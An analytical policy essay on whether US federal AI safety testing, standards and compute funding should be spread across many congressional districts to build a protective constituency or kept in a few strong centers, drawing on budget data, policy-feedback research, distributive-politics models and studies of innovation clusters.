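# Spreading AI safety spending across regions to build political constituencies that protect it

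## The proposal and the programs it would protect

Lawmakers in the United States tend to defend federal programs that bring jobs and money to the places they represent. A program with work in many congressional districts therefore has many possible defenders, and supporters of weapons and space programs have long tried to spread work this way. The proposal would do the same with federal AI safety spending, which pays for testing AI systems for dangerous abilities, writing technical standards for them, and providing the computing power ("compute") that researchers need to study how they go wrong. The government would place evaluation centers, compute and standards jobs in many districts. Local universities, employers and workers would then form a constituency, meaning people and organizations that gain from a program and can press lawmakers to keep it.

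Suppose a state university in Kansas hosts a federal center, with forty employees, that tests how much new AI models could help someone make a biological weapon. A new president or a new majority in Congress wants to close it, believing that the work is wasteful or holds back industry. Would those forty jobs be enough to save the center, and would the answer change if thirty states had similar centers?

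### What there is to spread

The proposal would have little to protect at the moment. The main body is a small Commerce Department unit that tests new AI models and has had three names in about three years. The Biden administration set it up as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. By November 2026, it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The latest change follows the federal government's wider switch from "artificial intelligence" to "super intelligence", which Terrill (2026) describes in *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon*. "Federal AI center" is a plainer label that fits all three names.

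The federal AI center belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency for measurement and technical standards. NIST has facilities in only three states, Maryland, Colorado and Hawaii, according to *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), a House Science Committee briefing paper for a budget hearing. In April 2026 a new director of the center lost the job within days. The next one resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has filled in since. The center has also stopped publishing its research. Two former colleagues of the center's officials told the Associated Press that the officials now report informally to the White House.

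The center's budget is tiny. For fiscal 2026, which ran from October 2025 to September 2026, Congress told NIST to spend "no less than $55,000,000" on AI research and measurement, and "up to $10,000,000" of that on the center, according to the text quoted in Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations*. The center's British counterpart has about eight times as much. Because the $10 million is only a maximum, an administration could give the center much less, spend the difference on other AI work at NIST to meet the $55 million minimum, and still comply with the instruction as written.

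The rest of the $55 million pays for NIST's wider AI work, including measurement research and technical guidance. The best-known product of that work is the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organizations that build or use AI.

Compute comes through a different agency, the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the country's university research. Its pilot of the National AI Research Resource gives researchers shared computing that few universities could buy for themselves, and Congress provided $30 million for it in fiscal 2026. The pilot serves AI research in general, so safety researchers get only a share. Funding for the pilot and NIST's AI work totals $85 million, roughly a tenth of one percent of the $78 billion spending act that contains both.

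### How Congress provides the money, and how it can stop

Most federal programs depend on two kinds of law. An authorization creates a program or permits spending on it, while an appropriation provides the money. The federal AI center has no authorization of its own, but a House committee approved a bill in June that would provide one, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

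The money comes from an appropriation, which Congress usually passes every year. NIST and NSF both get theirs from the Commerce, Justice and Science act. The fiscal 2026 version passed the House by 397 votes to 28 and the Senate by 82 to 15, in a package with two other bills. Those margins show broad support for the package but are weak evidence of support for the center, which was a line or two in the accompanying instructions. Because an appropriation expires, opponents of a program can leave it out of the next bill instead of having to repeal it. If Congress misses its deadline, it normally passes a continuing resolution, which temporarily funds agencies at about the previous year's level.

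Congress can also use earmarks, which direct money to a named project in a named location. NIST's earmarks came to $663 million in fiscal 2026, more than a third of the agency's budget and over sixty times the center's allowance. Strategic Partnerships' *NIST secures boosted $1.85B budget request under appropriations agreement* lists some of the recipients, including a research center at Washington State University, a health science complex in Maine and the University of Kansas Cancer Center. The rules call for a clear link to the agency's mission, but lawmakers evidently interpret this requirement broadly. NIST money already reaches many districts through these earmarks, but it isn't for AI safety.

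The weakness of earmarks is that they last only as long as the annual spending bill. Congress funded fiscal 2025 with a full-year stopgap, and the Congressional Research Service (2026) traces cuts in that year's Commerce, Justice and Science accounts to the removal of the previous year's earmarks. NIST had no earmarks in 2025. A testing center that depended on them would have lost its federal money that year without any lawmaker voting specifically against it.

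Reconciliation is a faster route to bigger changes. It lets the Senate pass tax and spending measures by simple majority, while most bills need 60 of 100 senators to end debate. Republicans used it in July 2025 to repeal part of the Inflation Reduction Act, the clean-energy subsidy law that Democrats had passed by the same procedure in 2022. Reconciliation mostly concerns taxes and spending that continue automatically under permanent law. The federal AI center depends on annual appropriations, so it is less exposed to reconciliation than a tax credit is.

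Even after Congress appropriates money, a president may refuse to spend it or delay spending it, which is called impoundment. A 1974 statute restricts the practice, and Congress added further restrictions in the fiscal 2026 act. Agencies had to submit spending plans within 45 days, and they could not cut or shift money for any program in the accompanying report without the committees' approval. In November 2026, the Stand Up for Science Foundation, an advocacy group, still warned in *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills* that without stronger language in the next act, the administration could keep delaying and redirecting research money.

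### The unsettled budget for fiscal 2027

The Trump administration has asked for more money for the federal AI center and has not tried to close it. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026), a presentation by two NIST officials, lists a planned increase from $11 million to $28 million. The House Science Committee puts the new total at $27 million, with 34 new staff positions for AI work. Both increases start from a base slightly above the $10 million in the 2026 instructions. The same request would cut NIST's overall budget by more than half.

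| NIST funding, $ millions | 2025 enacted | 2026 enacted | 2027 request | 2027 House bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory programs, including AI | 857.2 | 843.9 | 729.2 | 725.4 |
| Earmarks | 0 | 663.2 | 0 | 274.6 |
| Everything else | 299.8 | 340.0 | 124.8 | 299.8 |
| Total | 1,157.0 | 1,847.1 | 854.0 | 1,299.8 |

Lawmakers who like having NIST money spent in their states and districts do not necessarily fund NIST's own work, so local projects may not protect research. According to Gates and Szakal, NIST's budget grew by $690 million between 2025 and 2026, and earmarks account for 96 percent of the growth, while money for the laboratories fell by $13 million. The House bill for 2027 includes another $275 million for local projects but gives the laboratories slightly less than the president requested.

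The White House's request is also odd because it would enlarge a program with almost no geographic base while abolishing the NIST program with the widest one. That program, the Manufacturing Extension Partnership, has 51 centers covering every state and Puerto Rico.

None of this is final. In May, the House Appropriations Committee voted 32 to 28 for a bill that would cut funding for NSF, the agency behind the shared-computing pilot, by 20 percent, according to AERA's *House Appropriations Committee Advances FY 2027 CJS Bill Affecting NSF* (2026). The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released five funding bills on November 12. Its *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* names artificial intelligence among the research fields the committee wants NIST and NSF to support. Meanwhile, the agencies are running on a stopgap that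 Congress passed on September 1. It expires on December 11, according to Smith's *House Clears FY2027 CR, Now to the President* (2026).

### How often federal programs die

In 2010, the political scientists Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell published a study testing the old saying that a government program, once begun, never ends. They tracked what later Congresses did with all 2,059 federal domestic programs that Congress created between 1971 and 2003. UChicago News' *Harris School professors study the lifespan of legislation* reports that in each of its first ten years, a program had a 4 to 5 percent chance of ending or changing into something else, and about a 1 percent chance of outright termination.

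If 1 percent of new programs end each year, just under a tenth are gone within a decade. If 4 to 5 percent end or change each year, between a third and two-fifths have done so by then. Most of the risk is therefore that a program will be changed rather than ended. The federal AI center seems to have followed this pattern so far. It has kept a budget but no longer has "safety" in its name, and the administration now justifies a larger budget partly on the grounds of America's "technological and marketplace dominance over foreign competitors".

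Partisan turnover, a change in which party controls the White House or a chamber of Congress, raises the risk that a program will be cut or ended. Berry and his colleagues found that a program was more likely to end the more the current Congress differed from the one that created it. Terminations jumped in the first year of the Reagan administration, when Republicans had just taken the Senate and gained 35 House seats, and cuts jumped again after the Republican victories of the 1990s. When the old majority lost a tenth of its seats, spending on programs fell by about 4 percent, a real but fairly modest effect. The effects of a new Congress and a new president are hard to separate when both arrive at once, as they did under Reagan.

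The next test of this kind begins in January 2027, when both chambers of Congress change hands while a Republican president stays in office. Democrats won at least 258 of the 435 House seats in the November 2026 midterms, a gain of 44, and 56 seats in the Senate, according to ABC News' *Democrats clinch a historic House majority of at least 258 seats* (2026). Based on the 2010 findings, the programs most exposed to the new Congress are those that Republicans created in the last two years, so the findings have little bearing on a center that began under Biden. Democrats are also well short of the two-thirds in each chamber needed to override a veto. For the next two years, an attempt to cut AI safety spending would more likely start in the White House than in Congress, though after the 2028 election it could start in either.

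The study is an imperfect fit for the federal AI center. Congress never passed a law creating the center, so there is no founding majority to compare with later ones. The data also stop in 2003, before the parties moved as far apart as they are now. Eric Patashnik, a political scientist at Brown University who studies what happens to reforms after they pass, argued on a Niskanen Center podcast that polarization and close elections have made laws harder to protect. His main example is the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law. It survived a decade of Republican attacks but lost its requirement to buy insurance and several of the cost controls its designers thought most important.

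Berry and his colleagues found that programs grow safer once they are about ten years old. Patashnik cites a later book, *Congress in Reverse* by Jordan Ragusa and Nathaniel Birkhead, as agreeing with them. It broadly does, but it describes a different pattern of risk. Ragusa and Birkhead studied repeals of laws and found that the chance of repeal rises for about a decade after the president signs the law. If their pattern is the better guide, a three-year-old program has most of its dangerous period ahead of it, and a lack of early threats is little evidence that it will last. They also found that laws passed with votes from only one party are more likely to be repealed than laws with support from both, even when the total number of votes is the same.

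How a program is funded also affects its survival. Stuart Kasdin, a public administration scholar on the same podcast, found that programs were more likely to survive as entitlements, which pay everyone who qualifies, or as tax breaks than under annual appropriations. Patashnik adds that, other things equal, larger programs tend to outlast very small ones. The federal AI center is small and relies on annual appropriations, and a testing center cannot easily become a tax credit.

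According to Howell, older programs are better protected partly because outside interest groups and the programs' own staff have had time to build up around them. Spreading the money across regions is an attempt to get that protection sooner. The federal AI center already has some supporters. OpenAI has asked policymakers to increase the center's funding, and in April 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, sent House appropriators a letter with 26 signatories asking for the same. The signatories are mostly policy groups, AI companies and trade associations, with a few university names such as Carnegie Mellon and Berkeley, and they include no governors, mayors or local chambers of commerce.

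## The case for spreading the money

Supporters want to spread the money so that governors and mayors have a reason to sign the next letter asking Congress to fund the federal AI center.

Safety testing has trouble attracting defenders on its own. If federal testers discover that a new model can guide an amateur through making a pathogen, and its developer fixes the problem before release, the whole country is safer. But each person's risk of dying in a disaster falls only slightly, and nobody can point to the disaster that didn't happen. The developer, however, knows exactly how much money the testing cost it by delaying the product.

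Members of Congress have little to gain from such work either. *Greasing the Wheels* (Evans 2004), a book on how congressional leaders use local projects to win votes, explains why with an argument from the political scientist David Mayhew. A representative can credibly claim credit for a local project because constituents reasonably assume that nobody else in Congress cares enough about their district to secure it. On a national question, one member's effort changes little, so taking a popular position earns about as much credit as working to pass a law.

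A local center would give AI safety spending a visible benefit in addition to its invisible one. At the imagined center in Kansas, federal money pays forty salaries, the host university hires faculty and builds secure computing rooms around the center, and a few local firms win contracts. All of them would lose something if the center closed, and a state university usually knows how to reach its congressional delegation. If a budget proposal would close the center, the state's senators hear from the university president, the mayor and the staff. They hear from almost nobody who wants the savings, since a $10 million center costs each American about three cents a year. If thirty states had centers, sixty senators would face the same pressure, enough to end debate on most bills.

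The IRA's designers hoped for much the same sequence, according to Scholars Strategy Network's *Harnessing Local Politics to Ensure Lasting Clean Energy Policies*. The case for spreading AI safety money has to be pieced together from research on other programs. Studies of policy feedback explain where a program's defenders come from, and studies of distributive politics explain why lawmakers fund projects in one another's districts.

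In *The Flood*, Leicht makes a parallel argument about private money in AI policy. Employees of AI companies are about to become rich as their employers go public, and many may give to political causes. Leicht wants those donations to reach many organizations with different politics, partly because opponents can easily attack a cause concentrated in only a few places. The same reasoning would apply to a single federal center, but Leicht is writing about campaign and advocacy money, not government spending.

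### Programs that create their own defenders

In a 1935 book about tariffs, the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider wrote that "new policies create a new politics". He argued that a law changes who has money, who organizes and what people expect from government, and that these changes shape the next fight over the law. Until then, scholars had mostly treated policy as the result of political struggle. Political scientists now call the effect he described policy feedback.

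Pierson (1993), in *When Effect Becomes Cause*, sorted the effects into two kinds. One kind, resource effects, comes from what a policy gives people and the reasons it gives them to organize. After Congress made Civil War veterans' pensions more generous, for example, the veterans organized to demand more. In Sweden, unions administered the unemployment insurance funds, which gave workers a practical reason to join, and the unions grew powerful. In both cases, the policy created much of the later pressure on government. AI safety has no regional lobby today, but if Pierson is right, that is weak evidence that none would form once the money arrives.

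Interpretive effects come from what a policy leads people to notice and believe. Pierson relies on Douglas Arnold, a scholar of Congress, who argued that voters respond to a policy only if they notice a result and can trace it to a government action and to politicians they can reward or punish. Traceability weakens as more steps and uncertainties come between the law and the result. A manufacturer can see how a tariff affects profits, while a shopper rarely connects the price of a shirt to trade policy. Arnold added that people are more likely to notice an effect when they live or work near others who share it.

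AI testing does badly on both conditions. Its main result is that an accident doesn't happen, and even an expert would struggle to show that a particular test prevented one. A job at a federal laboratory is much easier to notice and trace, and coworkers and neighbors share an interest in keeping it. Supporters plan to rely on people's interest in keeping these jobs to protect the testing.

Pierson also describes how policies can "lock in" when people make commitments that are hard to reverse. After the Second World War, federal housing and transportation policies encouraged Americans to build their lives around suburbs and cars, which limited what later governments could do about energy or school segregation. A university that builds secure facilities and hires permanent faculty for AI testing would make a similar commitment, on a far smaller scale.

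Social Security, the public pension program that Congress created in 1935, is the classic example of a program that built a constituency to protect it. Older Americans were once the least politically active age group and became the most active. Campbell (2012), in *Policy Makes Mass Politics*, credits the program with contributing to this change in three ways. It gave older people money and free time, since most could now afford to retire. It visibly tied their well-being to a government program, so they took more interest in politics and felt more able to influence it. It also gave them a shared identity as recipients, which gave interest groups a reason to recruit them. The effects were strongest among poorer pensioners, who depended most on the checks. When politicians later threatened the program, older people used their new political strength to defend it.

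Lock-in also helped protect the American pension program. Workers' contributions pay for current retirees' pensions, so replacing the system with private savings would have required one generation to support its parents and save for its own old age at the same time. Pierson argues that this made any major privatization unthinkable under Ronald Reagan. In Britain, which had no mature equivalent, Margaret Thatcher's government managed a large shift toward private pensions.

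Forty salaries in Kansas can't build the public support for AI safety that monthly checks built for Social Security. But a program may not need millions of recipients to protect it. Patashnik and Zelizer's *The Struggle to Remake Politics* considers reforms whose benefits are spread thinly over the general public, as those of AI safety would be. The public rarely organizes to defend such reforms, because each person has too little at stake. Those that last typically do so because they shift institutions in favor of common interests, or because they pay service providers enough that the providers want to protect the money. Supporters of spreading have the second route in mind, with universities and laboratories as the providers. I put more weight on this narrower claim than on the comparison with Social Security, since it doesn't depend on support from voters who have never heard of the federal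 AI center.

### When feedback fails or turns against a program

Patashnik and Zelizer wrote their 2013 article because they thought scholars had concentrated on the successes. Even Social Security had a weak start. The government began collecting the payroll tax in 1937 but did not plan to pay retirement benefits until 1942. A separate assistance program for poor older people was already paying benefits and was more popular. In 1939, Congress moved the first Social Security benefits up to 1940, made them more generous and extended them to groups such as surviving dependents. Advocates still worried about the program's survival in the mid-1940s, and Congress strengthened it again in 1950. These repairs to the original design gave the program's defenders time to organize.

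The planners of Model Cities, an urban renewal program of the 1960s, wanted to concentrate money on about a dozen distressed cities to see whether intensive help could break the cycle of poverty. By the time Congress passed the law, 227 congressional districts were eligible, nine more than a House majority, and the total budget had not grown. Each place received too little to care much about keeping the program, and within a few years it was folded into another funding stream. This precedent is awkward for supporters of spreading the money, because spreading it thinly can help a bill pass but leave nobody with a strong reason to defend the program afterward.

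Patashnik and Zelizer give several other conditions under which feedback tends to fail:

- **Opponents keep their institutional base.** When Congress deregulated airlines in 1978, it also arranged to abolish the board that had protected them from competition. The 1986 tax reform left the process for writing tax bills unchanged, and the loopholes came back.
- **The law passes narrowly.** A large losing side has a reason to keep fighting, especially if it is a whole party.
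- **People stop believing in the policy.** They may decide that it doesn't work, or that the emergency behind it has passed.
- **The agency in charge is weak.** The federal housing department lacked the independence to fight residential segregation around 1970, even though courts and advocacy groups supported the effort.

The federal AI center would meet only some of the criteria on this list. Both parties have supported it in some form, so a bill to spread its work might avoid a party-line vote. But it has a very small budget, no law of its own, and little independence. Regional money could help with the budget, but wouldn't by itself strengthen the center's legal position.

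A policy can also damage its own support by creating new opponents or turning potential supporters against it, which is known as self-undermining feedback. In 1988, Congress expanded Medicare, the public health insurance program for older Americans, to cover prescription drugs, and charged older people for it. The richest were to pay up to $800 extra. Opponents falsely claimed that everyone would pay the maximum, and support collapsed even among poorer people who stood to gain the most. Congress repealed the law about a year later.

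Pierson gives the example of the environmental and consumer laws of the early 1970s, which applied to many industries at once and made executives in different businesses aware of their common interests. Companies responded by forming or reviving political organizations such as the Business Roundtable and the US Chamber of Commerce. An AI testing program with the power to delay products could provoke AI companies to organize in the same way, regardless of how much it benefited Kansas.

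The Civil War pensions are the most difficult case for supporters because they created opponents as well as defenders. Veterans fought for larger payments, but middle-class reformers came to see the pensions as a patronage scandal. According to research that Campbell cites, the scandal helped delay universal public pensions for decades. Regional testing centers that looked like favors to powerful lawmakers might survive but damage the reputation of AI safety.

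### Why lawmakers pay for one another's projects

Policy feedback suggests who might defend the Kansas center once it exists, but not why a representative from Ohio would vote to pay for it. That question is the subject of distributive politics, the study of how lawmakers divide spending that everyone pays for but that benefits particular places.

Suppose a project costs $10 million and is worth $6 million to the district that gets it. The country as a whole loses $4 million. But if all 435 House districts share the cost equally, the host district pays only about $23,000 in taxes for a $6 million benefit, so its representative has good reason to want the project. The other 434 districts would each pay $23,000 and get nothing. If the House voted on the project by itself, and every member considered only their own district, it would lose 434 to 1.

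Representatives can get around this by bundling their projects and voting for the whole package. The results depend on how many districts take part.

| Districts with a project | Tax cost to each district | Net result for a district with a project | Net result for a district without one | Net result for the country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $23,000 | +$5.98 million | −$23,000 | −$4 million |
| 218 | $5.01 million | +$0.99 million | −$5.01 million | −$872 million |
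| 435 | $10 million | −$4 million | No such district | −$1.74 billion |

A bare majority of 218 representatives can therefore pass a package that leaves each of their districts about $1 million better off, mostly at the expense of the other 217. The package could grow to include 260 districts and still leave each of them slightly better off. Once all 435 have a project, every district loses $4 million. Yet no representative can avoid the loss by acting alone, because giving up the local project would cost the district $6 million in benefits and save it $23,000 in taxes.

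In 1979, the political scientist Barry Weingast proposed that Congress includes every district because members don't know beforehand who will be in the winning majority. *Equilibrium Impotence* (Wallis and Weingast, 2005) restates his explanation in simple form. Many different majorities of 218 could form, and a member who is left out still has to pay. Let *b* be the benefit of a project and *c* its cost. If every district gets a project, each gains *b* − *c*. If a random bare majority forms, each district has about an even chance of a project and pays about half of *c* either way, so it can expect to gain about (*b* − *c*)/2. When projects are worth more than they cost, including everyone therefore roughly doubles each district's expected gain.

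However, the argument fails with the numbers in the table. Each district loses $4 million if every district gets a project and about $2 million on average under the gamble, so both are worse than having no projects. A project that is poor value therefore needs some other source of support.

Economists treat wages and contracts as part of a project's cost, but Evans points out that a politician can present money spent in the district as a benefit. Suppose a representative counts half of a project's $10 million cost as a gain for local workers and suppliers. The project now seems to be worth $11 million, and a project in every district looks better than either the gamble or no projects. This helps a program survive, but it also means that survival would be poor evidence of the program's value.

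Sharing costs also affects the size of projects. Weingast, Shepsle and Johnsen (1981) formalized this idea, which became known as the "law of 1/n", in *The Political Economy of Benefits and Costs*. Chen and Malhotra (2007) explain in *The Law of k/n* that the original model assumes each lawmaker chooses the size of the local project while the district pays only 1/*n* of the bill, where *n* is the number of districts. With 435 districts, a representative would favor spending another dollar at home as long as it did about a quarter of a cent's worth of good. Overspending should therefore get worse as the number of districts grows.

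Studies of city councils and other single-chamber legislatures support the prediction that more seats bring more spending. Evidence from two-chamber legislatures is mixed. In American states, spending rises with the size of the upper chamber but not the lower one. Since Congress also has two chambers, the model explains lawmakers' incentives better than it predicts how much they will spend.

The model leaves out the benefit to everyone else, which matters most for AI safety. The Kansas center might be worth only $6 million to Kansas and still be a good use of $10 million if its testing is worth more than $4 million to the rest of the country. Supporters can argue that the local benefit wins votes for spending that the national benefit justifies. That argument works only if the regional centers do useful safety work.

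### Evidence from votes in Congress

Congress has favored small, scattered projects since its early years. Wallis and Weingast estimate that the federal government spent about $60 million on transportation between 1790 and 1860, including about $41 million on lighthouses, harbors, roads and similar works around the country. Large canals, which helped a few districts at everyone's expense, mostly had to rely on state funding. The federal AI center has a similar problem because few lawmakers represent the places where it works, although its budget is so small that few have a strong reason to object.

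A House vote in 1998 provides a more direct test. The vote was on an amendment to remove all 1,653 local projects, worth $9.5 billion, from a highway bill. *Parochial Interests and the Centralized Provision of Local Public Goods* (Knight, 2003) compared each representative's vote with what the district stood to receive and pay. The vote suited this comparison because it concerned little except the projects, and because a single tax on gasoline paid the federal share.

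The amendment failed by 79 votes to 337. Representatives whose districts received more money were more likely to defend the projects. In one of Knight's main estimates, an increase of one standard deviation in local money, measured on a logarithmic scale, raised the probability of support by 16 percentage points. A similar increase in the district's tax cost lowered it by 7 points, though that result was weaker in some versions of the analysis. Republicans were less likely to defend the projects, even after Knight accounted for the money.

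This is decent evidence that local money affects votes, which is the link supporters most need to show. It is weaker evidence that local money helps programs survive, because the projects were part of a new bill with wide support, not an established program that the House had to rescue from a hostile president. Knight also acknowledges that some representatives may have been sending a message to constituents, since the outcome was so lopsided.

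Highway projects mainly benefit the places where they are built, whereas AI safety has a national purpose. Evans argues that leaders add local projects to broad national laws to win the last votes they need. Her opening example is from the tax reform of the mid-1980s. Before a committee vote in 1985, the chairman, Dan Rostenkowski, telephoned members to tell them about special tax breaks he had put in the bill for them, including help for stadiums in Cleveland and Miami. Members who planned to vote against the bill got nothing for their districts.

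The sponsors of the House bill to authorize the federal AI center could try something similar by adding regional testing sites. Like Rostenkowski, they would have to choose between rewarding only supporters and including everyone. Rewarding only supporters would leave more money for each site. Including everyone would give future opponents a local reason to keep the program, but could make each site too small to matter, as happened with Model Cities.

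## The case for keeping safety work in a few places

The 34 people the administration wants to add for AI work at NIST could form a good testing team if they worked in one building. Spreading them across thirty states would leave most states with one person.

People who favor keeping safety work in a few places can accept that local spending wins votes and still object that spreading the work would break up teams. Testing whether a model could help with a biological weapon takes people who understand pathogens, people skilled at getting around a model's safeguards, and engineers who can run thousands of trials. Few people have done this work, and many of them live around San Francisco, London or Washington, near the AI companies, nonprofit testers and government offices that employ them. Britain's AI Safety Institute chose San Francisco for its first overseas office, announced in 2024, partly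 to recruit there.

Some tests also require classified information. To find out whether a model gives useful help with a nuclear weapon, a tester has to know the right answers, many of which are classified. The testers therefore need security clearances, and the computers must be in secured rooms. For this reason, Anthropic worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the Energy Department agency that maintains the nuclear arsenal, to test its Claude models for nuclear risks.

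Computing is also cheaper in bulk. A data center needs a power connection, cooling, guards and technicians whether it holds a hundred chips or ten thousand. One large shared machine sits idle less often than thirty small ones, because research groups are busy at different times. Some experiments won't run on a small cluster, since the largest models have to run across many chips with very fast links between them.

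### How much clustering is worth

In *The Effect of High-Tech Clusters on the Productivity of Top Inventors*, Moretti (2021) used the patents of 109,846 American inventors to estimate what researchers gain from working near others in their field. The ten largest clusters held 69 percent of the country's inventors in computer science, 77 percent in semiconductors and 59 percent in biology. Moretti compared the same person's output when the local cluster in their field was larger and when it was smaller, and found that doubling the cluster's size went with about 5 percent more patents per inventor.

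That is a small effect for one person, but it adds up because most inventors work in large clusters. Imagine 900 inventors in one city and 100 in another, and move 400 of them so that each city has 500. The 100 already in the small city become about 11 percent more productive, but the other 900 become about 4 percent less productive, so total output falls by 2.5 percent. The real distribution is much more uneven. Moretti calculated that giving every city the same number of inventors in each field would cut the country's patents by about 11 percent.

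Supporters of spreading might accept that loss. A program that does 89 percent as much work each year still gets more done on average if spreading raises its chance of survival by about an eighth, say from 70 percent to 79 percent. But if about 90 percent of programs last a decade anyway, as the findings of Berry and his colleagues imply, even perfect protection would not make up for an 11 percent loss. The federal AI center is probably in more danger than the average program, so whether spreading is worthwhile depends on how much more.

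The 11 percent figure may also be wrong. Productive people might simply move to big clusters, or a local subsidy might raise both the number of inventors and their output. Moretti used two checks to rule out these explanations, and Wiebe (2026), in a comment under the same title that *The American Economic Review* published in July, found serious errors in both:

- **Inventors who moved.** If clusters matter, an inventor's output should change after a move to a larger or smaller one. Moretti's model did not actually use the changes in cluster size that came from moving. Wiebe's corrected version found no effect, although mistakes in the data about who moved could be hiding one.
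- **Growth from outside the city.** Moretti tried to isolate changes in cluster size that had nothing to do with local conditions, using the number of inventors in other cities. A coding error meant that the calculation compared different cities when it should have compared each city with itself over time. After Wiebe fixed it, the estimates were no longer statistically significant.

Wiebe's blog post *Moretti replication published in AER* describes eight smaller problems, some of which strengthen Moretti's result and some of which weaken it. The link between cluster size and patents is much stronger in the largest clusters than Moretti reported, which would roughly triple the loss from spreading inventors evenly. But patents from larger clusters also seem to be lower in quality, and adjusting for that returns the loss to about the original figure. So inventors in big clusters do patent more,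 but nobody can be confident that the clusters cause this.

Patents are only a loose proxy for safety testing. Moretti's estimate is about clusters that grow or shrink, so we can't use it to predict what happens when a team of 34 is split into 34 people working alone. A better argument for concentration than the 11 percent figure is that safety work needs teams of a workable size, and this argument doesn't depend on who is right about patents.

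### New hubs in new places

Moretti also looked at Rochester, New York, where the collapse of Kodak's film business halved the local high-tech cluster after 1996. By 2007, the productivity of inventors in the city who had never worked for Kodak had fallen by about a fifth relative to inventors elsewhere. Wiebe's two main criticisms don't concern this result, but it comes from a single city, where the decline of the largest employer could have hurt other inventors in many ways.

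Rochester also tops a list of places where two MIT economists, Jonathan Gruber and Simon Johnson, think the government should build up research. According to MIT's Sloan business school, their 2019 book, *Jump-Starting America*, proposed spending $100 billion a year on research and development, centered on 102 communities, and estimated that this would create 4 million jobs. In PBS's *Can an infusion of public R&D investment revitalize a lagging economy*, Johnson argued that the coastal hubs have become crowded, expensive and difficult places to do business. Dozens of other cities have educated workers, good universities and cheap housing, and he and Gruber think these cities mainly lack scientific infrastructure.

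This is a good argument against assuming that today's clusters are the only possible ones, but much weaker support for scattering a small program. If all 102 communities shared the money equally, each would get about $980 million a year, almost a hundred times the federal AI center's budget. That much money might attract enough researchers to a city to form a new cluster, while a forty-person center would have to hire from the existing labor market.

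Gruber and Johnson also want a bipartisan commission, rather than lawmakers, to choose the sites. Like the commission for closing military bases, it would draw up a list that Congress must accept or reject as a whole. The American Interest's review of *Jump-Starting America* (2019) noted that critics might find this unrealistic. A commission would probably pick better sites for AI testing than a committee chairman would, but representatives would find it harder to claim credit for winning one. That credit is supposed to be a large part of the program's protection.

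### What happened when Washington spread research money

Since 1979, the federal government has run a smaller experiment, the Established Program to Stimulate Competitive Research (EPSCoR), which directs money to states and territories that win little research funding in open competition. A state qualifies if it receives no more than 0.75 percent of the National Science Foundation's budget over five years. The program began with five participants and about $1 million. By 2022, 25 states and three territories were eligible, so half of all senators represented states that could benefit.

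EPSCoR has a modest record of building research capacity. GAO's *Better Reporting Could Give More Visibility into Gains in States' Research Competitiveness* (2022) compared participants with other states from 1972 to 2019. States that joined between 1980 and 1992 later won significantly more federal research money, but those that joined from 2000 onward did not, though they had had less time. Participants' success rate with NSF proposals rose from 20 to 27 percent between 2011 and 2020, but NSF's overall rate rose by almost as much, so the increase is weak evidence that EPSCoR was responsible. The National Academies' *The Experimental Program to Stimulate Competitive Research* (2013) concluded that research capacity had grown in eligible states, but in most cases not enough to change their relative standing, and that EPSCoR's contribution was hard to determine.

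EPSCoR has been very successful at building a constituency. In July 2025, the House Appropriations Committee proposed cutting NSF by almost a quarter but still set aside $250 million for EPSCoR, according to the Council of Graduate Schools' *House Appropriations CJS FY 2026 Bill Summary* (2025). The Senate committee wanted at least $255 million and told NSF to send 17 percent of its research funding to EPSCoR states where practicable, according to the Council's *Senate Appropriations CJS FY 2026 Bill Summary* (2025).

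People who favor concentration can reasonably see a warning in EPSCoR's growth. The program began by helping five places, and an evaluation by the research institute STPI found that it grew to 31 largely because the eligibility rules changed. Its supporters now want about a sixth of the country's main budget for university science. If AI safety funding followed the same path, there would be pressure to add more states whether or not they had anyone who could test a model.

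Kansas is an EPSCoR state, and Rep. Sharice Davids, a Kansas Democrat, publishes the programs she asks appropriators to fund. Her *Fiscal Year (FY) 2027 Appropriations Requests* lists EPSCoR or its equivalent at five agencies, along with MEP. It also lists NIST's general laboratory account, which pays for the federal AI center, but doesn't mention the center itself.

Davids also asks for money for Tech Hubs, a newer program for regional technology industries that Congress created in the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022. The Commerce Department's Economic Development Administration (EDA) runs the program. Congress authorized $10 billion over five years and has provided about $1 billion, according to EDA's *Regional Technology and Innovation Hubs (Tech Hubs)*. EDA designated 31 places as Tech Hubs, and in July 2024 it awarded 12 of them a total of $504 million.

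Six days before leaving office, the Biden administration announced awards for six more hubs. Howard Lutnick, the new commerce secretary, called the process "rushed, opaque, and unfair" in a Commerce Department statement and made the six winners compete again. According to a Commerce Department background note, losing hubs and their members of Congress had already complained about the awards. The lawmakers' complaints gave the new administration a reason to reopen the competition.

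But the program survived. In July 2026, the Trump administration announced $169 million in awards of its own, including $34 million for a hub in Kansas and Missouri that works on manufacturing biological products (EDA, 2026). Many of the lawmakers who will decide the program's future never voted for it (Wink, 2026, *The CHIPS and Science coalition is mostly gone. Its programs are not*). It is too early to know whether the hubs will build lasting industries. The first federally funded regional coalitions finish their grants next spring, according to Wink (2026, *The US government is running the biggest pro-entrepreneurship experiment in American history*). Some will then have to manage without the money.

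### Which safety work can move

Of all safety work, evaluation suffers most when the government splits it across regions. People who test for biological risks improve by comparing results and arguing about methods, which is easier when they work together. A company waiting to release a model also doesn't want to negotiate with thirty centers. Each additional site with access to an unreleased model, or to a list of its most dangerous answers, increases the risk of a leak.

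But those arguments are for a few strong centers, which don't all have to be in Washington or San Francisco. Companies can give testers remote access to a model. The Energy Department has seventeen national laboratories around the country, including Los Alamos in New Mexico and Oak Ridge in Tennessee, and several already do classified work. Kansas has a federal high-security laboratory for animal diseases in the same city as Kansas State University. The forty-person center makes much more sense as the country's main site for biological testing than as Kansas's share of every kind of testing. Dividing the work by specialty might support five or six centers, far fewer than the thirty that could put pressure on sixty senators.

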